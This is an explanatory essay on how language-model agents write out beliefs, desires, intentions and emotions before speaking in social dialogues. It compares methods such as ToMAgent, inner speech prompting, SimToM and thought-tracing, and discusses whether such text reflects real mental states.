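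Bratman's argument rests on the role intentions play for people who have limited time to think and need to coordinate their plans. Once Sharon has decided to ask Keith to share, she can stop considering whether to ask and start thinking about how. She also has a reason to rule out plans that conflict with asking him, such as pretending to be asleep. She will normally stick to her decision unless something relevant changes. Wanting to ask him does not by itself have these effects.

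A person can rationally have conflicting desires, but not conflicting intentions. Keith can want to have the blanket all night and also want Sharon to be warm, even if he realises he can't have both. But he can't rationally intend to keep the blanket all night and also intend to give it to her at midnight. Similarly, "I want to ask him, but I don't think I will" is an ordinary thing to say, while "I intend to ask him, but I don't think I will" is peculiar.

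What Sharon should say may depend on whether Keith only wants the blanket or has already decided to keep it. If he hasn't decided what to do, she might persuade him by appealing to fairness or friendship. If he has, she may need to give him a reason to reconsider, perhaps by telling him that she can't feel her fingers.

An agent doesn't usually have to infer what its own character wants, because its prompt states this after the words "Your social goal is". For the agent playing Sharon, the goal is "Share the only blanket available". If it then writes "I want us to share the blanket", it is mostly repeating its instructions. The prompt also includes a hint that Sharon can stress the benefits of sharing, which almost gives her an intention as well as a desire. The agent still has to infer what Keith wants.

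The goal also works more like a commitment than an ordinary desire. The prompt for each line instructs the model to try its best to achieve its character's goal in a way that suits the character. A real friend might want the blanket at first, then decide that the other person's comfort matters more. A model with these instructions can still compromise, but it has less freedom to abandon its original goal.

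### What an emotion adds

Suppose Sharon wants to share the blanket and realises that Keith won't let her. She might be angry, sad, frightened or resigned, so this desire and belief alone don't determine her emotion.

One explanation is appraisal theory, which psychologists such as Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed from the 1960s onwards. In this theory, people's emotions depend on how they evaluate events in relation to what matters to them. They judge, often very quickly and without noticing, whether an event helps or harms them, who is responsible for it, what might happen next and whether they can cope. If Sharon blames Keith for being selfish, she is likely to be angry. If she is thinking mainly about the hours until dawn and doubts that she can stay warm, she is more likely to be frightened.

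One could object that these evaluations are just more beliefs. Sharon believes that Keith is being selfish, so a long enough list of her beliefs and desires might determine her emotion. Some theorists think that emotions arise from beliefs and desires in roughly this way.

But anger seems to involve more than the judgement that someone has behaved badly, since Sharon could make that judgement calmly. If she is angry, her heart may beat faster, and she may feel an urge to snap at Keith and find it hard to think about anything else. Appraisal theorists generally count bodily changes, feelings and urges to act as parts of an emotion, alongside the evaluation.

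These extra parts give a designer a reason to include emotion in a list for social dialogue, because they can change what Sharon says next even if her goal and her view of the facts stay the same. An agent playing Keith that tracked only her beliefs and desires might make her a reasonable offer when she was too angry to consider it.

Recognising an emotion is different from having one. Keith could understand that Sharon is miserable without feeling anything himself. Beaudoin and colleagues left out tests of empathy because they followed a model in which empathy means sharing another person's emotion while being aware that it is theirs.

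The same model distinguishes theory of mind from associating situations with feelings. Someone who sees people in black at a cemetery can infer that they are at a funeral and are sad, without considering any of them individually. An agent could similarly write "Sharon feels miserable" because people who are cold at night and have no blanket are usually miserable. A better test would involve someone who doesn't react to the situation as most people would. If Sharon swam in icy lakes for pleasure and had been looking forward to a hard night outdoors, "miserable" would probably be wrong, and the agent could avoid the mistake only by using what it knew about her.

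Likewise, a model can write "I feel guilty about not offering it" for Keith without feeling any guilt. Such a sentence is not evidence either way about whether language models have feelings of their own.

### Sentences that fit more than one heading

The differences between the five states are reasonably clear, but a single sentence can report several at once. Suppose Keith writes about Sharon, "She hopes I will offer." This attributes a desire to Sharon, since she wants him to offer. It also attributes the belief that he might, because people don't usually hope for something they regard as certain or impossible. Many psychologists also count hope as an emotion. All three labels are correct, so a researcher who has to choose one will leave something out.

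The same verb can express different mental states. In Hwang and colleagues' sample conversation, the playwright writes of the producer, "I hope to shift Miles's perspective". She has just said how she will try to do it, so this is close to an intention. Earlier, she writes that she hopes their collaborative approach will lead to a successful outcome. That is closer to a desire or an emotion, because the outcome isn't entirely up to her.

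"Feel" is just as flexible. According to Keith's notes, he feels that he needs the blanket more, which is a belief that could be false. "I feel guilty" reports an emotion, while "I feel cold" reports a bodily sensation, which doesn't clearly belong under any of the five headings.

Some researchers avoid these decisions by fixing the wording in advance. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, follow Shinoda and colleagues in having a model begin each private thought with a set phrase: "I believe that" for a belief, "I will" for an intention, "I want" for a desire, "I feel" for an emotion and "I know" for knowledge. This makes sorting consistent and easy to automate, but the phrase can mislabel the thought. For example, "I will be freezing by morning" would be sorted as an intention, although it is a prediction.

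"I know" causes a more serious problem, because what follows it may be false. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a customer called Alex assumes that a restaurant accepts same-day bookings, when it requires 24 hours' notice. If Alex had thought "I know that I can book for tonight", the opening words would have marked a false belief as knowledge.

A researcher could instead sort sentences by their meaning and allow more than one label for each. That would suit "she hopes I will offer", but it would require more judgement, and people would sometimes disagree. Either way, the labels are only partly arbitrary, because no sensible rule would classify "I want us to share the blanket" as knowledge or "we only have one blanket" as an emotion.

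The labels matter more for counting mental states than for generating the agent's dialogue. Hwang and colleagues give the model the whole passage when it writes its next line, without first sorting the sentences by type of mental state. If the passage includes "she hopes I will offer", the model playing Keith can use that sentence whether a researcher would later count it as a desire, a belief or an emotion.

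## How a model is made to write mental states down

A language model continues whatever text it receives. A developer who wants a sentence about what someone in a conversation wants can therefore ask for one in the prompt, or write the first few words and let the model finish the sentence. Several methods use these techniques, and they differ in how much the model writes and in what happens to its guesses about other people as the conversation continues.

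### Starting the thought for the model

Shinoda and colleagues generate the conversations for ToMATO with a method they call inner speech prompting. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B play two characters, each with a private goal and a personality. At every turn, the software starts the model's output with an opening bracket and a few words, such as "(I feel". The model finishes the thought, closes the bracket and writes the character's line in quotation marks. The software then deletes the thought, so the other copy receives only the line.

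The openings come in pairs. With the two campers as characters, they would be:

| State | Sharon, about herself | Keith, about Sharon |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "(I think" | "(I think that she thinks" |
| Knowledge | "(I know" | "(I think that she knows" |
| Desire | "(I want" | "(I think that she wants" |
| Intention | "(I will" | "(I think that she will" |
| Emotion | "(I feel" | "(I think that she feels" |

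Each conversation uses only one row. In the emotion version, Sharon would start every turn with "(I feel" and Keith with "(I think that she feels". A researcher could then compare Keith's guess with Sharon's statement. Shinoda and colleagues run the conversation again for each of the other four states, so no character writes about both its wants and its feelings in the same conversation.

This suits their purpose of writing test questions rather than improving an agent. One question might be what Sharon felt at her fourth turn. The right answer is the thought she wrote then, and the three wrong answers are thoughts she wrote at other turns.

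The fixed opening guarantees a thought of the right kind, but it also produces one when there is little to say. Each character speaks seven times, so the model would have to write seven sentences beginning "I feel" for Sharon even if her mood never changed. In Shinoda and colleagues' formula, the model receives its instructions and what the characters have said aloud, but none of the earlier thoughts, so Sharon's fifth thought could contradict her fourth, and no step in the program checks for this.

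### A paragraph, then a line

Hwang and colleagues call their trained agent ToMAgent. It makes two separate requests to the model at each turn. In the first, the model receives the context *H*, which consists of the scene, the speaker's private goal and the conversation so far, and writes a paragraph *m* about mental states. In the second, it receives both *H* and *m* and writes the utterance *u*. Hwang and colleagues summarise the process in a formula:

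P(*u*, *m* | *H*) = P(*u* | *m*, *H*) × P(*m* | *H*)

The left-hand side is the probability that the model writes this paragraph and then this line, given the context. Suppose the model playing Keith has a 60 per cent chance of writing that Sharon is too cold to give way. If it does, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Keith then offers to take turns with the blanket. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent.

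This is a standard rule of probability, so it holds for any paragraph and any line, even if the paragraph has no effect on the line and P(*u* | *m*, *H*) is the same for every *m*. The formula describes the order in which the model writes, and only an experiment can show whether the paragraph affects the line.

The prompt for the first step tells the model that it is a named person who has recently been talking to another named person, and states its social goal. It instructs the model to prepare for its next utterance by writing down compact mental states that can guide what it says. The model should stay close to the scenario and the conversation and avoid guessing beyond the evidence. The prompt then defines the example dimensions. Beliefs, desires and knowledge gaps have the definitions discussed earlier, intentions are specific actions or plans the speaker aims to carry out, and emotions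 are what the speaker is feeling.

In the prompt, instructions about form follow the scenario and the recent conversation. The model should write one paragraph of five or six sentences in natural prose, without lists, and then stop. About half the paragraph should concern the speaker's own states and half the other person's. The prompt includes suggested wording for the other person's states, such as "I think Sharon believes" or "It seems Sharon intends". The paragraph should cover at least three dimensions across the two people combined. A paragraph with Keith's desire, Keith's emotion and Sharon's belief would be enough, even though it left out what Sharon wants.

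Two of these instructions can conflict. At the start of a conversation the other person hasn't said anything, so a model that devotes half its paragraph to that person's mind has almost no evidence. It can decline to guess or fill the space with guesses, and the instruction about proportion encourages guessing.

The second prompt contains instructions to speak and act exactly as the character would, to pursue the character's goal and not to repeat what others have said. It includes the paragraph under the label "internal mental states (private)". The model can speak, gesture, perform an action, do nothing or leave, and it returns its choice in a fixed format that a program can read. That format also has a field for a mental state, even though the prompt has already supplied one.

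Any model that can follow instructions can carry out these two steps, even without the fine-tuning that ToMAgent receives.

### What "latent" means

Hwang and colleagues call the mental states their model writes down "latent", a word that could easily mislead readers. It means, in part, that the conversation partner doesn't see them.

The word also has a technical meaning. In statistics, a latent variable is something that researchers do not observe but use to explain what they do observe, as when they explain a student's marks in several exams by a single underlying ability. Someone who saw only the campers' conversation would be in a similar position with *m*. To work out how likely a line was, they would have to consider every paragraph that might have come before it and add up the probabilities:

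P(*u* | *H*) = Σ P(*u* | *m*, *H*) × P(*m* | *H*), summed over every possible *m*

ToMAgent never does this sum. It writes one paragraph and uses that.

Researchers also use "latent" for the activity inside a neural network, the numbers that the model computes as it processes each word. *m* is ordinary English that the model writes out and then reads back as part of its next prompt. Anyone running the program can print it, so it is not latent in that sense. Finding "I feel guilty" in Keith's paragraph is therefore different from finding something like guilt, or even a representation of Keith's guilt, in the network's internal activity, which Hwang and colleagues' method doesn't examine.

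### A play without a price

One of Hwang and colleagues' sample conversations illustrates the method. Sophia James has written a play about her parents' lives and wants to sell the rights at a fair price to her friend Miles Hawkins, who owns a production company. Miles wants to buy them without using up his limited budget.

Two untrained copies of the model, which write no mental-state text, start haggling almost immediately. Sophia asks for $50,000, Miles offers $40,000, and she suggests $45,000. He says he will talk to his team. They agree to keep talking, and the conversation ends without a deal.

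Two copies of the trained agent behave differently. Before her first line, Sophia writes that Miles values her input and is eager to discuss a production. He hasn't spoken yet, so this is a guess, and it suits her goal. She asks whether he wants to discuss producing the play. Miles writes that she sees the production as a chance to bring her family's story to the stage and hopes his company can help. He tells her he is impressed but has a limited budget, and asks about something cheaper or smaller.

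In her next paragraph, Sophia writes that Miles probably sees the play as valuable despite his money troubles and wants to find a way to make it feasible. She plans to propose "a hybrid model" that starts small but could have broader appeal. She then suggests aloud a few community showings and perhaps some dates at local theatres. This is how the method is supposed to work, with her plan based on what Miles said and her spoken line based on the plan.

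Miles then writes that she seems excited and willing to go in stages. He also plans to propose a hybrid model that combines online performances with showings at small venues. But he says only that her idea sounds solid and that they should start with community showings, leaving out the online performances.

Both characters thought of a "hybrid model", even though Miles couldn't see Sophia's paragraph and she hadn't used the phrase aloud. Most likely, this happened because the same model was playing both parts and reacted similarly to similar material. An agent that correctly guesses what its own copy is thinking may not have needed to understand anyone else.

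Over the next few turns, Sophia writes that Miles wants to gauge the audience's reaction before committing, and she praises the showings as a way to gather feedback. Miles writes that he must balance her vision against his finances, and he promises to set aside some money. At her fourth turn, Sophia writes that he is practical and careful with money, so she will stress the long-term benefits, including word of mouth and media coverage. She then tells him that the showings could create a buzz, win better reviews and attract funding. Miles writes that a phased approach would reduce the risk, and he agrees to book some local venues.

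Before her last line, Sophia writes that she aims to secure a fair price for the rights. She then says that she is excited and that they should capture the essence of the story.

Hwang and colleagues consider this conversation more collaborative, more emotionally attuned and more focused on solutions than the first. It is friendlier, and it deals with Miles's budget, but in nine turns neither character mentions the rights or a price aloud. The first conversation got Sophia an offer of $40,000, so it arguably served her goal better. The comparison also can't show what the paragraphs contributed, because only one pair of models had been trained.

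The example also shows that ToMAgent revises its view of the other person by writing a new paragraph. The prompt includes the recent conversation but not the previous paragraph, so Sophia never has to check her opening guess that Miles was eager against what he said afterwards.

### Restricting what the model can use

Other methods have a model think about a character before it answers a question about a story. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, SimToM, which is based on simulation theory. It uses one prompt to pick out the events that a character knows about and a second to ask the question with only those events in view.

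In one example, a woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces it with oat milk. She adds cinnamon, and a customer receives the drink. The model must say what she believes the customer got. A model that reasons step by step about the whole story often answers oat milk, because that is what was in the cup. SimToM first removes the switch from the story, so the second prompt doesn't mention oat milk.

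On false-belief questions from ToMi, a standard test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67 per cent when it answered directly, 34 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 81 per cent with SimToM. Combining SimToM's two steps in one prompt worked much less well, probably because the prompt still contains the whole story when the model answers.

SimToM's first step produces a shorter story that doesn't describe any mental states. The woman's false belief is implied by the events left out. The second step receives only this shorter story, whereas ToMAgent's second step receives the full context as well as the paragraph and could answer from the context alone. SimToM's first step therefore has more influence on the answer, but its mistakes also do more harm. If the model mistakenly left out an event the woman had seen, the second step couldn't recover it.

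A filter like this removes little from a two-person conversation. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) introduces shoes-of-others prefixing, a method that doesn't depend on someone missing an event. It forces the model's output to begin "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", with the name of whichever character the question is about. The model continues from there and then answers. The method resembles inner speech prompting, but the opening doesn't specify a kind of mental state, so the same sentence can be used for all five.

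Starting a model's output with a phrase about another person's viewpoint improved its answers to ToMATO questions about what a character thinks, wants, feels and so on. The average score of Llama 3 8B, a small model, rose from 54.9 to 67.5 per cent. Starting the output with "Let's think step-by-step", which doesn't mention another person's viewpoint, raised the average to 64.0 per cent, about three-quarters of the same gain. With the viewpoint phrase, the much larger Llama 3 70B improved only from 81.4 to 83.1 per cent.

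The position of the words mattered a great deal. When Shinoda and colleagues put the same sentence at the end of the prompt instead of the start of the output, the small model's average fell to 51.6 per cent. Including the name mattered even more. In a separate comparison, changing "Sally's shoes" to "others' shoes" cut accuracy from 62.8 to 29.4 per cent, and "shoes of others" cut it to 16.2. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the lowest score suggests a more basic failure, such as the model not choosing one of the options, and the whole drop can't safely be attributed to a loss of perspective-taking.

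The method also requires the developer to write the beginning of the model's output, which OpenAI's service didn't allow at the time of the tests.

### Guesses that later evidence can change

*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, distinct from the similarly named ToMAgent, that keeps a running list of guesses about the other party. After the other party speaks, the model lists up to three guesses, each containing a belief, a desire and an intention, and gives each guess a confidence. The confidences must all be different and add up to 100 per cent. The model then writes its next line using the guess in which it has most confidence.

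The agent also uses that set to predict what the other party will say next. When the real reply arrives, a second model scores its similarity to the prediction from 0 to 1. In a step Yang and colleagues call counterfactual reflection, the agent then supposes that its guess was wrong and writes the reply the other party might have given in that case. If this new reply is closer to the real one, the agent adopts the new guess. It can also add a set, raise or lower a confidence, or delete a set whose confidence has fallen to zero.

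Suppose Keith's agent is most confident that Sharon thinks he is being selfish and that she plans to appeal to fairness. It predicts that she will say "We should split it." Instead she says "I can't feel my fingers." The mismatch gives the agent a reason to consider that she is frightened and isn't thinking about fairness. ToMAgent would see the same reply but would have no record of a failed prediction.

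This is an advantage because we can't observe Sharon's mind directly, but we can compare a predicted sentence with what she says. The comparison is still an indirect test, because a wrong guess about her mind can predict the right words. Sharon might say "We should split it" out of fear, or complain about her fingers as a tactic. The model also gives confidences because the prompt asks for them, and guesses marked 70 per cent may not be right 70 per cent of the time.

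*MetaMind*, described earlier, revises differently. Its first stage produces several hypotheses about a user's mental state. Its second stage, the "Moral Agent", checks each one against cultural norms, ethical limits and role expectations, and rewrites those that don't fit. It then selects one, favouring a hypothesis that is plausible in context and that the context makes more likely than it would otherwise be. "The user wants to feel understood" does poorly on the second criterion because it is plausible for nearly everyone. The third stage writes a reply, scores it for empathy and coherence, and tries again if the score is too low.

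It makes sense to check a reply against social norms, but checking a hypothesis about someone's mind against them is more questionable, because people often have thoughts that violate those norms. If the first stage infers that someone is making a romantic advance at work, the second may reinterpret it as a joke or a misunderstanding, which may be more polite but is not necessarily more accurate. If Keith is being selfish, an agent that replaced that inference with a more acceptable one would understand him less well.

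*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) adapts a lighter version of MetaMind to longer conversations. The main change is that the system updates its hypothesis about the user from turn to turn before the moral check.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents the most systematic method of revision, thought-tracing, which follows one character through a text. The model first separates the character's actions from the rest of the text and works out what the character perceived at each point. It then writes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking and gives each a weight of one quarter. At each later step, it extends every hypothesis to account for what has just happened.

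When the character acts, the model judges how likely that action would be if each hypothesis were true. It chooses from six answers, ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", which the program converts to numbers and rescales to add up to one. Suppose Sharon starts searching the car, and the four hypotheses about her receive 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each by the total of 1.6 gives new weights of about 0.56, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.06. If the weight is concentrated on too few hypotheses, the program draws four new ones at random from the old set, favoring those with more weight, so copies of strong hypotheses tend to replace weak ones. Finally, the model writes a summary of the weighted hypotheses for each step.

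In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, David is searching a room for an object. He opens a cabinet, so the trace records that he thought the object might be inside. He sees that the cabinet is empty, so the trace records that he was wrong. The same thing happens when he tries the stove.

The procedure is modelled on Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities from evidence, but it takes shortcuts. A full Bayesian update would multiply each hypothesis's old weight by the new likelihood, whereas in Kim and colleagues' formula the new weight depends only on the latest action, given the earlier events. A hypothesis that explained the previous action badly can therefore get the highest weight if it explains the latest one well, unless the random draw has already removed it. When the four hypotheses become too similar, the program has the model paraphrase them, which may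 change only their wording.

Liu and colleagues divide methods of this kind into prompting, which is meant to bring out abilities a model already has, and model-based inference, which builds an explicit model of someone's mind. Thought-tracing falls between the two. It borrows its structure from model-based inference, but the language model supplies every hypothesis and every likelihood, so the arithmetic won't correct the model's poor understanding if, for example, it misjudges why people search cars.

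| Method | What the model writes | When | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speech prompting | One thought about one kind of state | Before each line | The next thought starts afresh |
| ToMAgent | A paragraph about both parties | Before each line | A new paragraph replaces it |
| SimToM | The events a character knows about | Before answering a question | It doesn't |
| Shoes-of-others prefixing | Free reasoning about a named character | Before answering a question | It doesn't |
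| ToM-agent | Up to three sets of belief, desire and intention, with confidences | After each line from the other party | The agent compares predicted and real replies |
| MetaMind | Several labelled hypotheses about a user | Before each reply | A check against norms rewrites them, and one goes forward |
| Thought-tracing | Four weighted hypotheses about a character | At each step of a text | Actions change the weights, and weak hypotheses tend to drop out |

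For social dialogue, ToM-agent's approach looks the most promising in principle because it relies on the other party's next line, which the conversation already provides. However, using that line well takes more effort than collecting it.

### What the extra text costs

Hwang and colleagues report that ToMAgent generates an average of 251 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation, compared with 204 for the untrained model without mental-state text. They conclude that 47 extra tokens is a small increase and that the agent has learned to write compactly.

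That figure is hard to reconcile with their own example. Sophia writes a hidden paragraph before each of her five lines, and the last one alone is about 100 words long. Hwang and colleagues say they counted "conversation tokens", so the count probably leaves out most or all of the hidden text. If so, the 47 tokens mainly show that the trained agent says slightly more aloud.

ToMAgent needs one extra request to the model at each turn. This added about 4.5 seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor for both the smaller and the larger version tested, or roughly 40 seconds over nine turns. A person waiting for a reply would notice the delay, though faster hardware would shorten it. It hardly matters when two programs are talking to each other with nobody waiting.

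Inner speech prompting and shoes-of-others prefixing lengthen the model's output but need no extra requests. Methods that revise their guesses need many extra requests. Thought-tracing extends and weighs four hypotheses each time the character acts, which takes eight requests if each operation is separate. Yang and colleagues spent about two to three dollars on each conversation of up to ten rounds with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and warned that the wait could frustrate users. Hwang and colleagues cite the expense of exploring many hypotheses during a conversation as a reason to train the model in advance.

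Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, go further and train an assistant that writes no mental-state text before it answers, which avoids the delay. They simulate users whose goals, mood, concerns and trust in the assistant change as they talk. A teacher model sees a hidden record of these states and writes well-informed replies. They then train a second model, the finished assistant, on the conversations and replies without showing it the record. But if the assistant misjudges a user, a developer has no text to check for what it took the user to want.

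## Whose mental states the text describes

When an agent writes mental-state text, a reader has to work out whether it describes the agent or its partner. Before her third line in the conversation about the play, Sophia writes, "I feel excited about the opportunity to bring my parents' story to life." A turn earlier, Miles writes that he believes Sophia feels excited about the play's potential. Both sentences attribute excitement to Sophia.

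The language model wrote both sentences, but neither describes the model. Hwang and colleagues' prompt begins with "You are" and the character's name, so "I" refers to Sophia. A mental state in such text could belong to the model, to the character it plays, or to the partner, meaning the other party to the conversation. A reader who confuses the model with the character may conclude that the model is excited about a play. Confusing the character with the partner causes a different problem, because Sophia's paragraph can't establish how Miles feels, even if it can establish how she feels.

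### Two ways of counting

Own-state text is about the speaker, and partner-state text is about the other party. The two clashing numbering systems mentioned earlier label them as follows:

| Sentence in Sophia's paragraph | Kind of text | Hwang and colleagues | Shinoda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel excited." | Own-state | Zeroth-order | First-order |
| "I think Miles feels worried." | Partner-state | First-order | Second-order |

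Both conventions count how many steps away a mental state is, but from different positions. Shinoda and colleagues write questions for a test-taker who reads the conversation from outside, so Sophia's excitement is one step away and Miles's opinion of her excitement is two. Hwang and colleagues count from a participant's position, so for Sophia, her own feelings are zero steps away and Miles's are one.

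### More about the partner than the speaker

Although Hwang and colleagues' prompt asks for about half of each, the models wrote mostly about the partner:

| Share of partner-state text | Smaller model (3 billion parameters) | Larger model (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 71.9% | 77.7% |
| Trained (ToMAgent) | 78.2% | 82.4% |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the trained agent is better at inferring what others think and feel. The shares don't show this, since an agent can write more about its partner without being right more often. Training accounts for only a small part of the imbalance. The smaller model was already about 22 percentage points above an equal split before training, and training added about six more.

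The prompt may explain much of the rest. It includes the character's goal, which leaves less to say about what the character wants, and it has suggested wording for describing the partner but none for describing oneself. The count also depends on how one classifies sentences like "I think Miles feels worried", which attribute a belief to Sophia as well as a feeling to Miles.

### Reporting a mood or creating one

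When a person says "I feel excited", there is normally a fact about how they felt before they spoke. It is less clear that there is such a fact for Sophia.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to explain the problem. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and answers questions about it. A language model asked to do the same gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object, and when the player gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the player has the model generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had picked one at the start.

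Sophia's mood may be similar. According to her private notes, she thinks the play is worth a lot and would like a fair price, but there is nothing in them about excitement. If the model had written her paragraph again, it might have made her nervous about letting someone else stage her parents' lives. If so, the sentence created her excitement rather than reporting it, as a novelist can make a character excited by writing that she is.

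The context had already settled some of what the paragraph describes. Sharon's notes in the camping scenario describe her as extremely cold, so "I'm freezing" repeats them and "I'm perfectly warm" would contradict them. The situation can also suggest a mood without dictating it. A developer could generate the paragraph twenty times from the same context and count how often each mood appears. If Sophia is excited in half of them and nervous in the rest, the context didn't settle her mood. If she is excited in all twenty, the context made excitement very likely, though this still doesn't show that the model chose a mood before writing.

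In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could easily play twenty questions properly by recording its object in a monologue hidden from the player. Mental-state text could record a character's mood in the same way, but neither ToMAgent nor inner speech prompting carries that text over to the next turn. Sophia's excitement can therefore affect her next line, but it can affect later turns only through what she and Miles say aloud. A developer who wanted a more stable character could keep the earlier mental-state text in the prompt.

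Shinoda and colleagues avoid the question of whose mental states the text describes by defining a character's mental state as whatever thought the model writes for that character. This seems reasonable for fiction, and it avoids relying on human volunteers' reports of their own mental states, which can be inaccurate.

What an agent writes about its partner's mental state doesn't have the same authority. If Miles writes that Sophia is excited but she is nervous in her own paragraph, he is wrong. In the published conversation, though, her excitement first appears after he attributes it to her, so there may have been no fact about her feelings when he wrote that. By contrast, a human talking to a chatbot has feelings whether or not anyone writes them down, and the chatbot can't make them excited by writing in its hidden text that they are.

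### Actors and authors

Shanahan and colleagues compare a model to an improvising actor, who develops a character during the performance instead of studying a script beforehand. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares the model behind a chatbot to a novelist writing about a character. The improviser is a better comparison for an agent like ToMAgent, because an improviser controls one character and has to work out what the other performer is doing, whereas a novelist decides what everyone thinks.

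Both comparisons have the same weakness because actors and novelists have moods of their own. An actor playing Sophia could be bored while delivering her excited lines. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes the related point that pretending requires a person to adopt a role while keeping it distinct from their own identity. A language model can take on many roles but has no single character of its own to return to. Shanahan and colleagues go further and say "it is role-play all the way down", because they hold that the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or goals.

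They make this argument about models trained only to predict text. They accept that further training might start to break down the distinction between a model and its characters. ToMAgent and nearly every commercial chatbot have had such training.

Some philosophers would attribute more than a pretended mind to the characters, or to something close to them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a virtual entity that exists within a particular conversation, rather than to the model in the abstract or the hardware. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this criterion is too easily met to tell us much, since Chalmers himself allows that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it.

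*AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends the stronger claim that, on many philosophical accounts, language agents can have real beliefs and desires. One of its reasons is that, on some accounts, a state is a desire if it does what we ordinarily expect desires to do, and developers design the written states in these agents to do that. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They find good evidence that language models represent the world internally, but regard it as an open question whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to show that they have goals.

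Even if the argument in *AI Wellbeing* is correct, the desire to sell the play at a good price would belong to the agent playing Sophia, not to the model in general. The same model also plays Miles, who wants to protect his budget. If both characters' desires belonged to the model, it would have opposing goals in the same negotiation.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether playing a character changes what a model treats as true. The researchers had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. On their scale, an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1.

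With prompting alone, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time, but what it internally treated as true changed very little. Fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character increased how far it treated the character's mistaken beliefs as true by only 0.05. A more intensive method, training the model on a description of the character's outlook and then on its self-descriptions, increased this by 0.12. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 62 per cent of the time after the more intensive training, compared with 14 per cent after the simpler fine-tuning.

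The role had some effect even with a prompt, since the character's mistakes scored higher than other false statements on the same topics. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might detect how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model can write "I believe" for a character without treating the belief as true itself, and that enough training in one role can weaken this separation. ToMAgent's training covers many characters with different goals, so it probably doesn't make the model adopt any one character's beliefs.

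### When one model writes both parts

A novelist doesn't have to infer what a character wants. If one model writes a whole conversation and has read both campers' goals, then "I think Keith wants the blanket" isn't a guess. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much difference this makes. They used scenarios from Sotopia, the collection that also includes the blanket and the play, and compared three arrangements:

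- One model wrote the whole conversation, with access to both characters' goals and secrets.
- Two agents each played one character and saw only that character's information.
- Two agents each played one character but could also see the other's goals and secrets.

GPT-4 judged that characters achieved their goals significantly less well in the second arrangement, the only one that resembles ordinary conversation. In one task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find one they share. Agents that could see each other's lists did about as well as the single writer. On average, the single writer had a character name the mutual friend 13 per cent of the way through the conversation, compared with 39 per cent for agents with hidden lists. In one example, a character says hello and then immediately asks whether the other knows Jacob, the friend they share.

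In a bargaining task, agents that could see the other side's target price still did significantly worse than the single writer, probably because a writer who controls both characters can make the buyer agree. The single writer reached a deal in 94 per cent of conversations, compared with 30 per cent for agents with hidden goals.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations in which a single writer had produced both characters' lines, and had it play one character at a time with hidden information. The model now reached a deal 93 per cent of the time, but they think it had learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate. It barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to name someone early, which had worked for the single writer because that writer could see both characters' lists of friends, but the model could see only one.

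These results come from GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are now old, and the gaps may be much smaller with current models. But with any model, a conversation written entirely by one model that knows both speakers' goals can't show that an agent would have worked out what its partner wanted. Papers don't always make clear whether conversations were written this way. Zhou and colleagues had to read the source code of one well-known simulation of a small society to find out that an early version used a single model to write both sides.

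Later work has mostly kept the parties' information separate. Shinoda and colleagues hide each character's goal, personality and thoughts from the other, and find that this makes characters misread each other more often, which helps them test false beliefs. In ToMAgent, Hwang and colleagues' formal description of the context includes both agents' private goals, but their prompt has a space only for the speaker's, so the partner's goal appears to stay hidden. Hiding the goal makes text about the partner's mental state a real guess. That guess may still be easier than one about a person if two copies of a model tend to think alike, as in the "hybrid model" exchange.

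### Why "I feel" is weak evidence of feeling

A sentence is good evidence that a model feels something only if the model would be much less likely to write it without the feeling. "I feel excited" is weak evidence by this standard. Hwang and colleagues' prompt asks for emotions, and Shinoda and colleagues' software supplies the words "I feel" itself, so a model that felt nothing would be just as likely to produce the sentence.

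*Agentic Large Language Models* gives two further reasons for discounting such sentences. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so they can produce similar descriptions without having the feelings. Models can also play a character who claims to be conscious as easily as one who denies it. Prompts designed to provoke anxiety raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxation prompts bring the scores partly back down, but a model could give those answers by drawing on what people have written about anxiety.

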